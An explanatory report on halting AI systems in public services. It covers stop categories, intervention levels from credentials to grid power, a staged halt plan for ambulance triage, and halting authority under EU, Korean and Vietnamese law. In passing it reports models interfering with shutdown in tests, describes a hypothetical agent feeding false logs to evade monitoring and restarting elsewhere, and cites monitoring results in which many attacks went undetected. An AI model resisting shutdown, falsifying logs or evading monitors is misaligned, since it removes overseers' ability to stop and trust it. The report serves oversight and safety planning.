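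The Auditor General also examined a facial recognition service that checks people's identities before they use government services online, and that may later control online access to social assistance. The supplier's 2022 test covered 214 people, which the supplier's own report called too few. A demographic group that made up 5% of them would have had about 11 members. Even if the software had correctly accepted all 11, its true rate of wrongful rejection for that group could still be above 20%. The responsible ministry says that it has since introduced the service in phases, tested it with more diverse users and let people prove their identity in person instead. The Auditor General has not yet verified this account.

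Ontario's civil servants used some AI that would not have appeared in any inventory of approved systems. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 of them visited roughly 400 AI websites on government devices. Microsoft's security software gave 244 of these sites a score of five or less out of ten. The one approved chatbot accounted for only 6% of staff use. The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk sites.

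### Looking beyond the records

Suppose an inspector general audited two ambulance services using the same kind of evidence as at the Department of Agriculture. The first has an authorisation, a signed impact assessment and a complete inventory, but its triage software misses ten cardiac arrests a year. The second has no records, and its software misses two. The first would pass and the second would fail, but the inspector would still be right to criticise the second, because without records it could not show that its software was safer.

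Auditors can also test how a system responds, which requires only black-box access. In June 2026 TIGTA reported on the chat services that the IRS offers to people who owe tax. According to MeriTalk's *TIGTA Finds IRS Chat Applications Lack Performance Controls, Reliable Data*, the auditors identified 29 chatbot responses that did not give enough information, and 44 keyword searches that the chatbot did not recognise or answered inadequately.

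The auditors had more trouble finding out whether the chat services helped people. IRS data on live chats with human staff showed some employees handling as many as 603 conversations at once, although the system allows three. The IRS also asked chatbot users two survey questions and thanked them for their feedback, but did not collect the answers.

TIGTA had earlier audited the AI models that pick tax returns for examination. The IRS trained these models on current returns instead of the results of past examinations. Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs* reports that TIGTA wanted the IRS to use those results, where available, to monitor and improve the models.

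None of these auditors tested AI that controls physical equipment. GAO came closer in December 2024, when it reviewed AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for 16 infrastructure sectors, including energy and water. It found that none of the assessments properly measured the level of risk, because none combined the likelihood of a harm with its severity. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its guidance, and the department agreed. The review covered documents about whole sectors, so it could not have found a faulty controller at a particular waterworks.

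IRS policy now calls for independent reviews of all the agency's high-impact AI. In a similar review of an AI system that doses drinking water, the reviewer would need to compare the system's doses with laboratory results and watch the night shift run the plant with the system off.

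## How an AI system can be halted safely

A halt is any deliberate interruption of a running system, from disabling one function to shutting everything down. A waterworks that halts its AI system to observe how the night shift works without it could stop the dosing pumps altogether, keep them adding chemicals at the last rate the model chose, or switch them to a fixed rate that engineers set in advance.

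The safe way to halt an AI system that controls chemical dosing at a water plant depends partly on the river. If the incoming water stays the same, keeping the last dosing rate will probably be safe for an hour or two. If heavy rain has just muddied the water, that rate is already wrong. Stopping the dosing pumps is safe only if the plant also stops sending water to customers, and the town's reservoirs can supply them for only a limited time.

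A service's safe state is the condition it must reach if a halt is to do no further harm. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out that the Act never defines that state.

### Stop categories for machines

Factories have long had terms for the different ways to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

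A heavy spinning drum may stop sooner under category 1 than under category 0, because its motor can act as a brake. A robot arm holding something may need category 2 to keep its grip. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the machine powered and it could start moving again.

The hypothetical ambulance service's triage software could be halted in roughly the same three ways. In the first, similar to category 0, the cloud host closes the triage firm's account and transcripts and priorities disappear mid-call, so someone has to take over while callers are still describing their emergencies. In the second, similar to category 1, the service stops sending new calls to the software, lets call-takers finish the ones in progress, and then disconnects it. In the third, similar to category 2, the software keeps running but its priorities no longer reach the dispatcher,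 so staff can compare its answers with their own.

Regulators sometimes order a controlled stop. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

A safe state also has to last. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and set too few hand brakes to hold it. The train therefore also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. That locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked out and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez notes that the new rules dealt with how crews secure a train after it has stopped.

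An AI system could create a similar hazard. Suppose staff halt the dosing model and the pumps change to the fixed rate, but the pumps read that rate from a file on the model's server. A technician who later switches off the server would also remove the safe state.

### Safety systems separate from the controller

A chemical plant can't rely on its normal controller to reach a safe state, because the controller may be what has failed. Many plants therefore have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and shutdown valves. When a measurement such as pressure crosses a set threshold, this system brings the plant to a defined safe state, whatever the normal controller is doing. In a common design, a loss of power or signal has the same effect. The international standard IEC 61511 covers how engineers specify and maintain these systems.

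A waterworks could guard against a bad dosing model in the same way. A separate sensor would measure the chlorine in the treated water, and a simple relay would close the dosing valve if the level rose too high. If the level fell too low, the relay would close the outlet, since under-treated water can carry disease. Because the relay responds only to the chlorine level, it would protect equally well against a bad model, a software bug and a human mistake.

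A safety system protects only against what it measures, and an alarm gives much weaker protection than an automatic shutdown. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms went off, but staff attributed them to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The release of toxic gas killed four workers.

The safety system also needs protection from attackers. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The Indian Express (2026) reports a related concern that hackers could take over an AI kill switch and use it themselves.

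Ambulance triage has no physical sensor, such as a pressure gauge, to act as a safeguard, but the service can add a simple rule outside the model. If a caller says that the patient isn't breathing, the call-taker presses a key and the call goes to the top of the list, whatever priority the software gives it. The key can only raise a priority, so pressing it by mistake usually causes nothing worse than an unnecessary ambulance journey.

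Switching off when something fails suits a chemical plant better than an ambulance line. Callers are safe during a failure of the triage software only if they reach a person, so the telephone system should send calls to staff automatically whenever the software stops responding. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a proposal that raises the same problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes AI chips that stop working without valid authorisation. If such chips ran the triage model, an administrative delay in renewing the authorisation could switch off a working system.

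### Four patterns of stopping

Perez distinguishes four patterns of stopping, of which the escalator is the simplest. Anyone can see a person caught in the steps, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. Yet at Davis station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign worked. Call-takers who have never pressed their own stop button may hesitate as the riders did in February.

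Shutting down a process plant can itself cause an accident. The equipment holds hot, pressurized or reacting material, and cutting power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore follow a written sequence to shut the plant down.

On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stranded train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who heard a bang and then saw no other signal had to treat the lack of one as a danger signal.

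A modern passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. In 2013 a London Underground carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that. They saw little sign that anyone had noticed, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track.

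Perez's fourth pattern is a group of AI agents that act through several firms' computers. Each firm can stop only its own part. By the time someone intervenes, an agent may have sent messages, placed orders or changed records, and halting it doesn't undo any of these. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, a capable agent may also find a way around the halt.

A single service can fit several of these patterns. In the ambulance case, a call-taker may notice that a call has been given a dangerous priority as easily as a rider sees someone trapped on an escalator. But calls in progress need an orderly handover, just as a process plant needs an orderly shutdown, and diverting callers to a neighbouring service could overwhelm it, as on a railway.

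Perez also examined how often anyone stops AI that is doing harm, using two language models from different companies to classify 1,213 incidents from a public database. In about 80% of the incidents, nobody had stopped the system. Where the harm was physical or the system was an agent, the missing element was usually the technical means to stop it. These findings are tentative because they rest on language models' judgements about what somebody could have done.

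### Where people can interrupt an AI system

A language model can't do anything in the world by itself. When someone asks it to send an ambulance, it produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into an action. Perez points out that people can stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking its password or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone could intervene to halt an AI system. Each level has an owner with technical control, who may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. A halt can be narrow or broad at the same level. For example, someone could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

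*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges similar measures in escalating steps, starting with detection and monitoring. The developer or cloud provider then disconnects the system or revokes its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses). The remaining steps, in order, are shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting its grid power.

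The table combines these accounts and adds levels that matter to an ordinary public service. The speeds are rough estimates for an owner who is willing to act and has practised.

| Level | Who holds the control | Likely speed | What else stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | Operator or provider | Seconds, if the switch exists | Little or nothing | The rest of the system |
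| Credential | Operator, provider or cloud host | Seconds to minutes | Other work that uses the credential | Instructions already sent; access through unknown credentials |
| Account | Provider or cloud host | Minutes | Everything else in the account | Copies in other accounts |
| Model | Developer or cloud host | Minutes to hours | Every service using that model on that host | Copies elsewhere; the program that was using the model |
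| Data centre | Data centre operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers in the building | Copies elsewhere |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | Hours or longer | Other traffic on the same connections | The system inside the building; any connection that officials miss |
| Grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Minutes to cut, but much longer to take effect | Anything else on the same supply | Equipment on backup power; copies elsewhere |

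Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the least disruptive measure or combination of measures that will halt the incident. Whoever orders the halt also needs to know who owns the control, how to reach them and how to check that the halt worked. If the ambulance service only has the phone number of the triage firm's sales office, it may not be able to use most of the measures in the table on a Saturday night.

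Some products can halt an AI system at several levels. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft, which sells the product, says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

These controls help only once someone notices a problem. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Twenty went undetected in every trial, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often the monitoring fails in everyday use.

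At OpenAI, the people who respond to alerts must pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to The Next Web (2026). The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. Pausing when in doubt makes sense for an agent in a research laboratory, where a pause usually does little harm.

At its busiest, the ambulance service receives 60 calls in half an hour. That is far too long to wait before intervening if the software is dangerous, but shutting it down completely over a false alarm could also delay ambulances. The service therefore needs a smaller first step that it can take within a minute or two.

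### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

Cutting the power is often a good way to stop a nearby machine. A waterworks, for example, could safely cut power to the computer that runs its dosing model if the pumps had another controller. Colgan and colleagues consider a different case, a US data centre running an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop" and put it last because it is the least precise and most costly measure.

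In one example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented equipment. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. The model's developer has no operational control over the firm's copy, and nobody has a full list of the credentials the agent has created. The agent also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

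To halt an AI system by cutting its power, officials would first have to find the building where it runs. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites. Data centres also have batteries and generators, which kept them working without the grid in two recent events. A grid operator that cut the supply might therefore black out the neighbours without stopping the AI system.

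Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly, and that the realistic route is through the courts. Meanwhile, the system might restart on other computers, perhaps abroad. Their analysis covers only systems that can't restart elsewhere quickly, because cutting power to one site is unlikely to stop a system that can.

Cutting the power can do damage even if it stops the AI system. Perez warns that it may destroy or corrupt the logs investigators need. It might also shut down other essential services hosted in the same data centre, possibly including the ambulance service's own telephone system.

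Much of this argument depends on a firm that won't act or an AI system that resists, and an ordinary fault in triage software involves neither. The triage firm could switch off its product soon after the ambulance service called, so nobody would need to cut the power. The Brown paper is more relevant to rare cases in which the usual controls have already failed. Even then, it doesn't show that cutting power is useless. Cutting power could still work against a system on known hardware with little backup power and no copies elsewhere.

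### When people are too slow to intervene

An operator can use several of Sharma and Pursiainen's four oversight modes at once or switch between them, which allows another kind of partial halt. If supervisors begin to doubt a system that normally runs without approval, they can require it to get approval before each important action.

Relying on a person to halt an AI system doesn't work for the fastest parts of an electricity grid. Equipment that balances load or isolates a faulty line may have to act within a few cycles of the current to stop a failure from spreading. In Europe, each cycle takes 20 milliseconds, while a person needs about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal. More than twelve cycles would pass before an engineer pressed a button, and far more before the engineer understood the problem.

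People can halt an AI system that helps run a power grid, but they have to prepare the halt in advance. If the system only recommends settings every few minutes, engineers can disconnect it while simpler automatic controls keep the grid stable. If it acts within milliseconds, a separate controller without AI has to take over automatically when the system's output leaves certain limits. Engineers choose those limits and test the switchover in simulation beforehand, because nobody could correct a bad switchover in time.

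Handing control to an engineer during a crisis also has risks. Sharma and Pursiainen note that AI may behave unpredictably when events differ from its training data, but that people under stress take in less information and make more mistakes. Many alerts arriving at once make this worse. Where possible, the automatic controls should bring the equipment to a safe state before handing it over, so that the engineer has time to think.

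### Keeping the means of halting out of the system's reach

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a system must not be able to tamper with the controls used to halt it. For the ambulance service, that means the triage software should have no password that lets it change the telephone routing, the stop control or the stored logs. Instructing the model to accept shutdown is not enough, because it may not follow the instruction.

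The stop control also has to check who is using it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The ambulance service could give its duty managers a physical key or a separate login for the stop control. Each shift would need a spare in case the only person with access is asleep.

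### A staged halt for the ambulance service

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a busy Friday, call-takers at the hypothetical service notice that the software has given low priority to two patients in cardiac arrest. The triage firm updated the software on Tuesday, and nobody yet knows whether the update caused this. The duty manager has a four-stage plan.

| Stage | Who acts | What changes for callers | Main weakness |
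|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze updates | Provider and cloud host | Nothing | The fault remains |
| Return one type of call to staff | Operator | Some callers get a person using question cards | Uses up staff time |
| Switch to the previous version | Provider | Perhaps a short interruption | The older version may have the same fault |
| Shut down | Operator, then provider | All callers get a person using question cards | A queue grows at busy times |

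The service has to start preserving logs before the first stage, because every later step changes the system. Someone copies the call recordings, the priorities and the record of staff overrides to storage that the software can't alter. The triage firm does the same with its prompts, outputs and version records. The firm and the cloud host also suspend any routine deletion of relevant data.

Freezing updates means the firm stops changing its triage rules, its instructions to the model and the model version. This makes the fault easier to investigate and prevents a hurried repair from adding another fault. The freeze works only if the host lets the firm keep using the same version of the model. The firm may also need an exception for urgent security repairs.

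Next, the duty manager returns calls about suspected cardiac arrests to staff. Eleven call-takers have 660 working minutes an hour between them. A call takes 5 minutes with the software, so 120 calls take 600 minutes and leave 60 spare. Using question cards instead takes 10 minutes, 5 more per call, so 12 calls an hour, or one in ten, can move to cards without creating a lasting queue.

The service can't let the software choose those calls, since it may be mistaking cardiac arrests for minor cases. Call-takers have to ask every caller whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. If this adds 15 seconds to each call, it uses 30 of the 60 spare minutes, leaving enough time to move only six calls an hour to the cards. The service should calculate this limit before an emergency, because a broader category such as chest pain could easily exceed six calls an hour.

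Switching back to the previous version may solve the problem without using more staff time. If Tuesday's update caused the fault, this could restore reliable priorities within minutes. But the triage firm must have kept the old version ready, and the host must still offer the model that version used. The firm also needs to test the old version on recordings of cardiac arrests before relying on it. Switching back won't help if both versions use the same faulty model.

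If that doesn't help, the manager shuts the software down. The telephone system stops sending it new calls, and call-takers use their cards to finish any call still in progress. The manager tells everyone on the shift that the software is off, so that nobody waits for it to assign a priority. The triage firm then revokes the software's access to the dispatch system. Someone makes a test call to check that no new priority reaches the dispatcher's screen.

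After ambulance dispatch software is halted, its earlier mistakes remain in the dispatch list. If twenty patients are waiting and two nurses can each check a case in two minutes, they need twenty minutes to review the whole list. They should start at the bottom, where the software would have put a cardiac arrest it had missed.

The manager can skip stages. If the software starts assigning priorities almost at random at the peak, the manager should shut it down at once, even though a queue will form. The manager can also go straight to shutdown if the same two errors are found on a quiet, fully staffed night.

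## Who may order a halt under present law

The duty manager who shut down the triage software on a busy Friday needed both a working stop control and halting authority, the legal power to order a halt.

Five kinds of people or bodies can hold this authority. Their powers vary between countries and statutes, so the table gives typical cases.

| Holder | What it may stop | What it has to show | How fast | Who can challenge the halt |
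|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's staff | The operator's own use of the system | Whatever the employer's rules require | Seconds to minutes | Managers, who can reverse it |
| Provider | The product, for one customer or all of them | A ground in the contract, or a legal duty to correct a fault | Minutes, once it decides | The operator, under the contract |
| Sector regulator | A product, permit or service in its field | A breach or danger, as its statute defines it | The same day in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | The firm, often only after the halt |
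| Court | Whatever the parties to the case control | A legal claim, plus likely serious harm for an urgent order | Hours at best, often years | The losing party, in a higher court |
| Government using emergency powers | Whatever the emergency law covers | Usually imminent and serious danger | Hours to days | Affected firms, in court, usually afterwards |

In his study of AI incidents, Perez found 241 in which the system was halted. Private organisations, such as the developer, withdrew the system in 76 cases. Agencies or governments ordered a halt in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms and cloud hosts stopped the system in 34, and automatic cut-offs inside it did so in the remaining 32.

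Perez also examined 632 incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but something it needed was missing. In 506 of them, he judged that the technical means existed but nobody had clear authority to use them. That figure is partly due to his coding rules, which treat harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of those of physical harm. If the same pattern holds in public services, the missing element is more likely to be authority for a benefits system and technical means for a dosing controller.

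### The operator's staff and the provider

Staff get most of their authority to halt a system from their employer. At the ambulance service, a supervisor can override the software only if managers have said who may stop it and whether that person must telephone a director first.

In some industries, the law partly settles who may order a halt. California's safety rules for oil refineries let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and let the qualified operator in charge order one. The EU AI Act will require organizations that operate high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it lets each organization decide how much authority is necessary.

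A call-taker without clear authority to stop the software has a reason to hesitate. Everyone will know who caused any queue that forms after a halt, but if the software stays on and a patient dies, the blame may fall on the provider or on nobody. A written rule protecting staff who stop the software in good faith would reduce this imbalance, though it might also lead to more unnecessary halts.

The provider's authority comes mainly from its contract. The triage firm may reserve the right to suspend its product for security reasons or unpaid bills. If it suspends the product wrongly, the ambulance service can sue, but a court would probably rule long after the callers needed help. A careful operator would negotiate a contract requiring a warning before any suspension, except when the product is putting patients in immediate danger.

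### Three duties on firms and operators in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires a "stop" button. The provider must build it into the system and describe the oversight measures in the instructions. The operator's overseers decide whether to press it. Perez points out that no public authority may press the button or order anyone else to.

Article 26(5) requires the operator to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the operator has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The Act's definition of risk comes from EU product law and covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A single wrong priority might not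 meet that test, but two missed cardiac arrests in one evening very likely would.

Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and that the operator has no independent way to find risks that remain when staff follow them. The criticism is fair where an operator sees only the system's output. It is weaker for an ambulance service, which learns from hospitals what was wrong with its patients and may notice a pattern before the provider does.

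The article makes no exception for an operator that cannot run its service without the AI system. But it also sets no deadline for suspending the system; the words "without undue delay" apply to informing the provider and the authority. If the software failed at the peak, the duty manager could argue that waiting two hours for the nine extra staff was lawful. No court has ruled on this, and the argument would be much weaker if people were dying during the wait.

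Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty depends on conformity, which can differ from safety. Suppose the triage firm set its own pass mark at 95% of cardiac arrests and its software catches 96%. The software may conform to the Act and still miss 20 of the 500 arrests the service handles in a year. If the firm learns that a conforming system presents a risk, it must investigate and inform the authority, but Article 20 does not clearly require it to switch the system off.

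The duty can also move to a body that is badly placed to carry it out. A company or public body that puts its own name on a high-risk system generally becomes its provider in law. If the ambulance service renamed the software "Regional Triage" and presented it as its own product, the service could take on the duty to correct or disable it, while the triage firm still controlled the code. The firm would have to give the service information and reasonable technical access, but the Act requires this mainly to help show that the system conforms. It does not set out how the two would stop the system together.

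Perez describes the arrangement as a chain of notifications. The operator informs the provider and the authority, and the provider informs its distributors and other customers. The Act sets the order in which they are told of a problem but not the order in which they must act, and it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

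### What European authorities can order

Articles 79 to 82 of the EU AI Act give national authorities their main powers over AI systems. Under Article 79, an authority that has good reason to think a system presents a risk evaluates whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the responsible firm or body to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, which may be shorter under other EU product law. If the firm or body does not take adequate action by then, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system.

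In the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, a "recall" includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. A national authority can therefore use a recall to stop triage software that is already answering calls. A "withdrawal" only stops further supply, so an authority that ordered one instead would keep the software from new customers, but existing customers could continue using it.

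Article 80 covers providers that have wrongly classified a system as not high-risk. Under Article 81, if one member state restricts a non-compliant system and another objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was, every member state must act against the system. Article 82 lets an authority require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This would be the most useful power against triage software that met a low pass mark.

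Firms have some protection against these orders. Before it acts, the authority normally has to give the firm at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this step if the danger is urgent. It also has to give its reasons and explain how to appeal. A national court would usually hear the appeal. An ambulance service that would lose software it depended on might want to appeal too, but whether it could depends largely on national law.

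Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Withdrawing a model could disable the products of many firms that had done nothing wrong, including the triage firm. The Commission can also request less drastic changes to a model, and would usually have good reason to try those first.

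If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office may supervise the system in place of a national authority. National authorities remain in charge in some exceptional cases, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A public service would need to find out in advance which office to contact.

Some of these powers already apply, though the 2026 Omnibus delayed the duties on high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank, the Omnibus left the general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets separate dates for the main high-risk sections.

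| Provision | Who acts | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e), built-in stop | Provider builds it, operator's staff use it | No; from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and emergency systems |
| Article 26(5), duty to suspend | Operator | No; same date |
| Article 20, duty to correct or withdraw | Provider | No; same date |
| Articles 79 to 82, market surveillance | National authority | Yes, since 2 August 2026, but of little use yet against high-risk systems |
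| Article 93, measures against general-purpose models | Commission | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

Authorities can do little with their market surveillance powers yet because they evaluate a system against the Act's requirements, and those for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The rules that define a high-risk system are also delayed, so Article 82 probably applies to no system before December 2027. For the ambulance service, the wait could last until August 2030. Until then, an authority that wanted to stop the software would probably have to use other law, such as medical device or data protection rules.

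### Emergency shutdown in South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of a central government agency can request that a developer, user or supplier of technology covered by the act activate an emergency shutdown, if the agency head considers it necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

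A minister could use this provision to ask K-water to turn off automated dosing at Hwaseong. If a sudden shutdown would leave the town without safe water, K-water could argue that it had good cause to refuse. That would be a sensible use of the exception, but it makes the provision weakest against systems that a service cannot run without.

The government can only recommend that firms build a shutdown function. An agency head could therefore request a shutdown from a company that has no way to perform one. Perez also doubts the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated organisation behind it. Spreading the power lets a ministry that understands water treatment act without waiting for the science ministry, but two ministries could send the same company conflicting requests.

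Under South Korea's newer AI Basic Act, the science minister can, after an investigation, order a business to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties, and can fine a business that disobeys. This slower power might end the supply of an unsafe system, but it was not designed to immediately halt one that is harming people.

Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Operators and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. The competent state agency can also require a suspension, a recall or a new assessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to refuse to act.

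Vietnam also has a power over older systems that the EU lacks. Systems already in use when its law took effect have 18 months to comply in health care, education and finance, and 12 months elsewhere. During that time, the state can still suspend or end the operation of a system that it determines risks serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. But the criterion is broad, and a provider might struggle to prove that an agency had misjudged a risk that had not yet caused harm.

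### A survey of forty AI rulebooks

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies to find out how common such provisions are. He included national, regional and international instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, along with technical standards and the policies of leading AI companies. He left out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. He says the list is probably incomplete even by his own criteria.

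For each instrument, he recorded whether it contains a binding provision that gives a public authority the power to order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires the ability to halt to be built in. He also recorded what the halt would affect, such as a running system, a service, a product's presence on the market or the development of a new model. He counted an order to end a violation if obeying it could mean taking the system out of use, but not measures that only cut off an individual user.

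Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, South Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's AI law, California's AI Transparency Act, and two sets of Chinese rules, on generative AI and on humanlike chatbots. The California law is a marginal case because it cuts off individual customers while the system keeps running for everyone else. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

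Only the EU AI Act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a running system. None of the seven fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may restart. China's chatbot rules come closest on evidence, since they require a provider that limits or stops its service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records.

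The figure of seven in forty depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. They all deal with much the same problem, and none requires a halt. Counting them as one entry would make the figure seven in 28. The list also omits White House memorandum M-25-21, which imposes a duty to discontinue non-compliant AI. Since the list includes company policies, the memorandum arguably belongs on it too.

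The decision to leave out sector laws matters more for public infrastructure. An aviation regulator does not need an AI law to ground an aircraft, and a transport department does not need one to suspend a permit for driverless cars. The survey shows convincingly that AI laws rarely provide for a halt, but not how often a regulator could halt AI in a power station or a hospital under older law. In the United States, where Perez found no AI-specific law empowering an authority to halt a running system, older law is the main source of such power. A bill now before Congress would change that.

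### Older powers: three historical cases and a recent one

A regulator can stop an automated system quickly when its statute allows emergency orders. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes. China had grounded it on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March. The aircraft's automatic flight-control software, which was conventional software rather than AI, could push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

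The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before investigators had established the cause. Its order took effect immediately and applied to every aircraft of that type flown by American airlines or in American airspace. Boeing and the airlines could challenge it in court only afterwards. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, about 20 months later, but each aircraft needed specified repairs before it could fly again. Perez notes that AI law has no comparable process for halting a system, having it repaired and checked, and then allowing it to return to service under conditions.

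A court stopped the Dutch government's use of SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication). The system combined government records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights organisations sued the state in 2018, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

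The organisations won without having to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused a particular person. The court found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy, and that the system, whose risk model the government had kept secret, was not transparent enough to check. It declared that the legislation had no binding force, which removed the legal basis for using SyRI, and the government did not appeal. The case took nearly two years, which would be far too slow for a dangerous triage system but was more tolerable for SyRI, which officials could replace with ordinary fraud investigations.

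Courts can sometimes move faster. An American court can issue a preliminary injunction before a full trial if the claimant is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. The court also weighs the harm to both sides and the public interest. In a case about ambulance software, the judge would have to consider both the callers who would wait in a queue if the software were halted and those to whom it might give the wrong priority. Someone also has to bring the case, and a patient given the wrong priority may never find out that software assigned it.

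A regulator that issues permits can halt an AI system by suspending them, as California did with Cruise's driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, effective immediately.

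The department gave two main reasons. It considered the vehicles unsafe for public operation, and it said Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. It set no end date but told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. The halt was partial, since it applied only in California and did not cover test cars with a safety driver. Two days later, Cruise itself stopped its driverless cars in other states. Misrepresentation could matter for public services too, since a regulator can rarely judge an AI system without accurate information from the company.

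An authority can use data protection law against an AI system. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Under the same law, a European authority could ban an ambulance service from processing callers' data with unlawful software. It would need to find a data protection breach, however, and software can assign dangerously wrong priorities while handling data lawfully.

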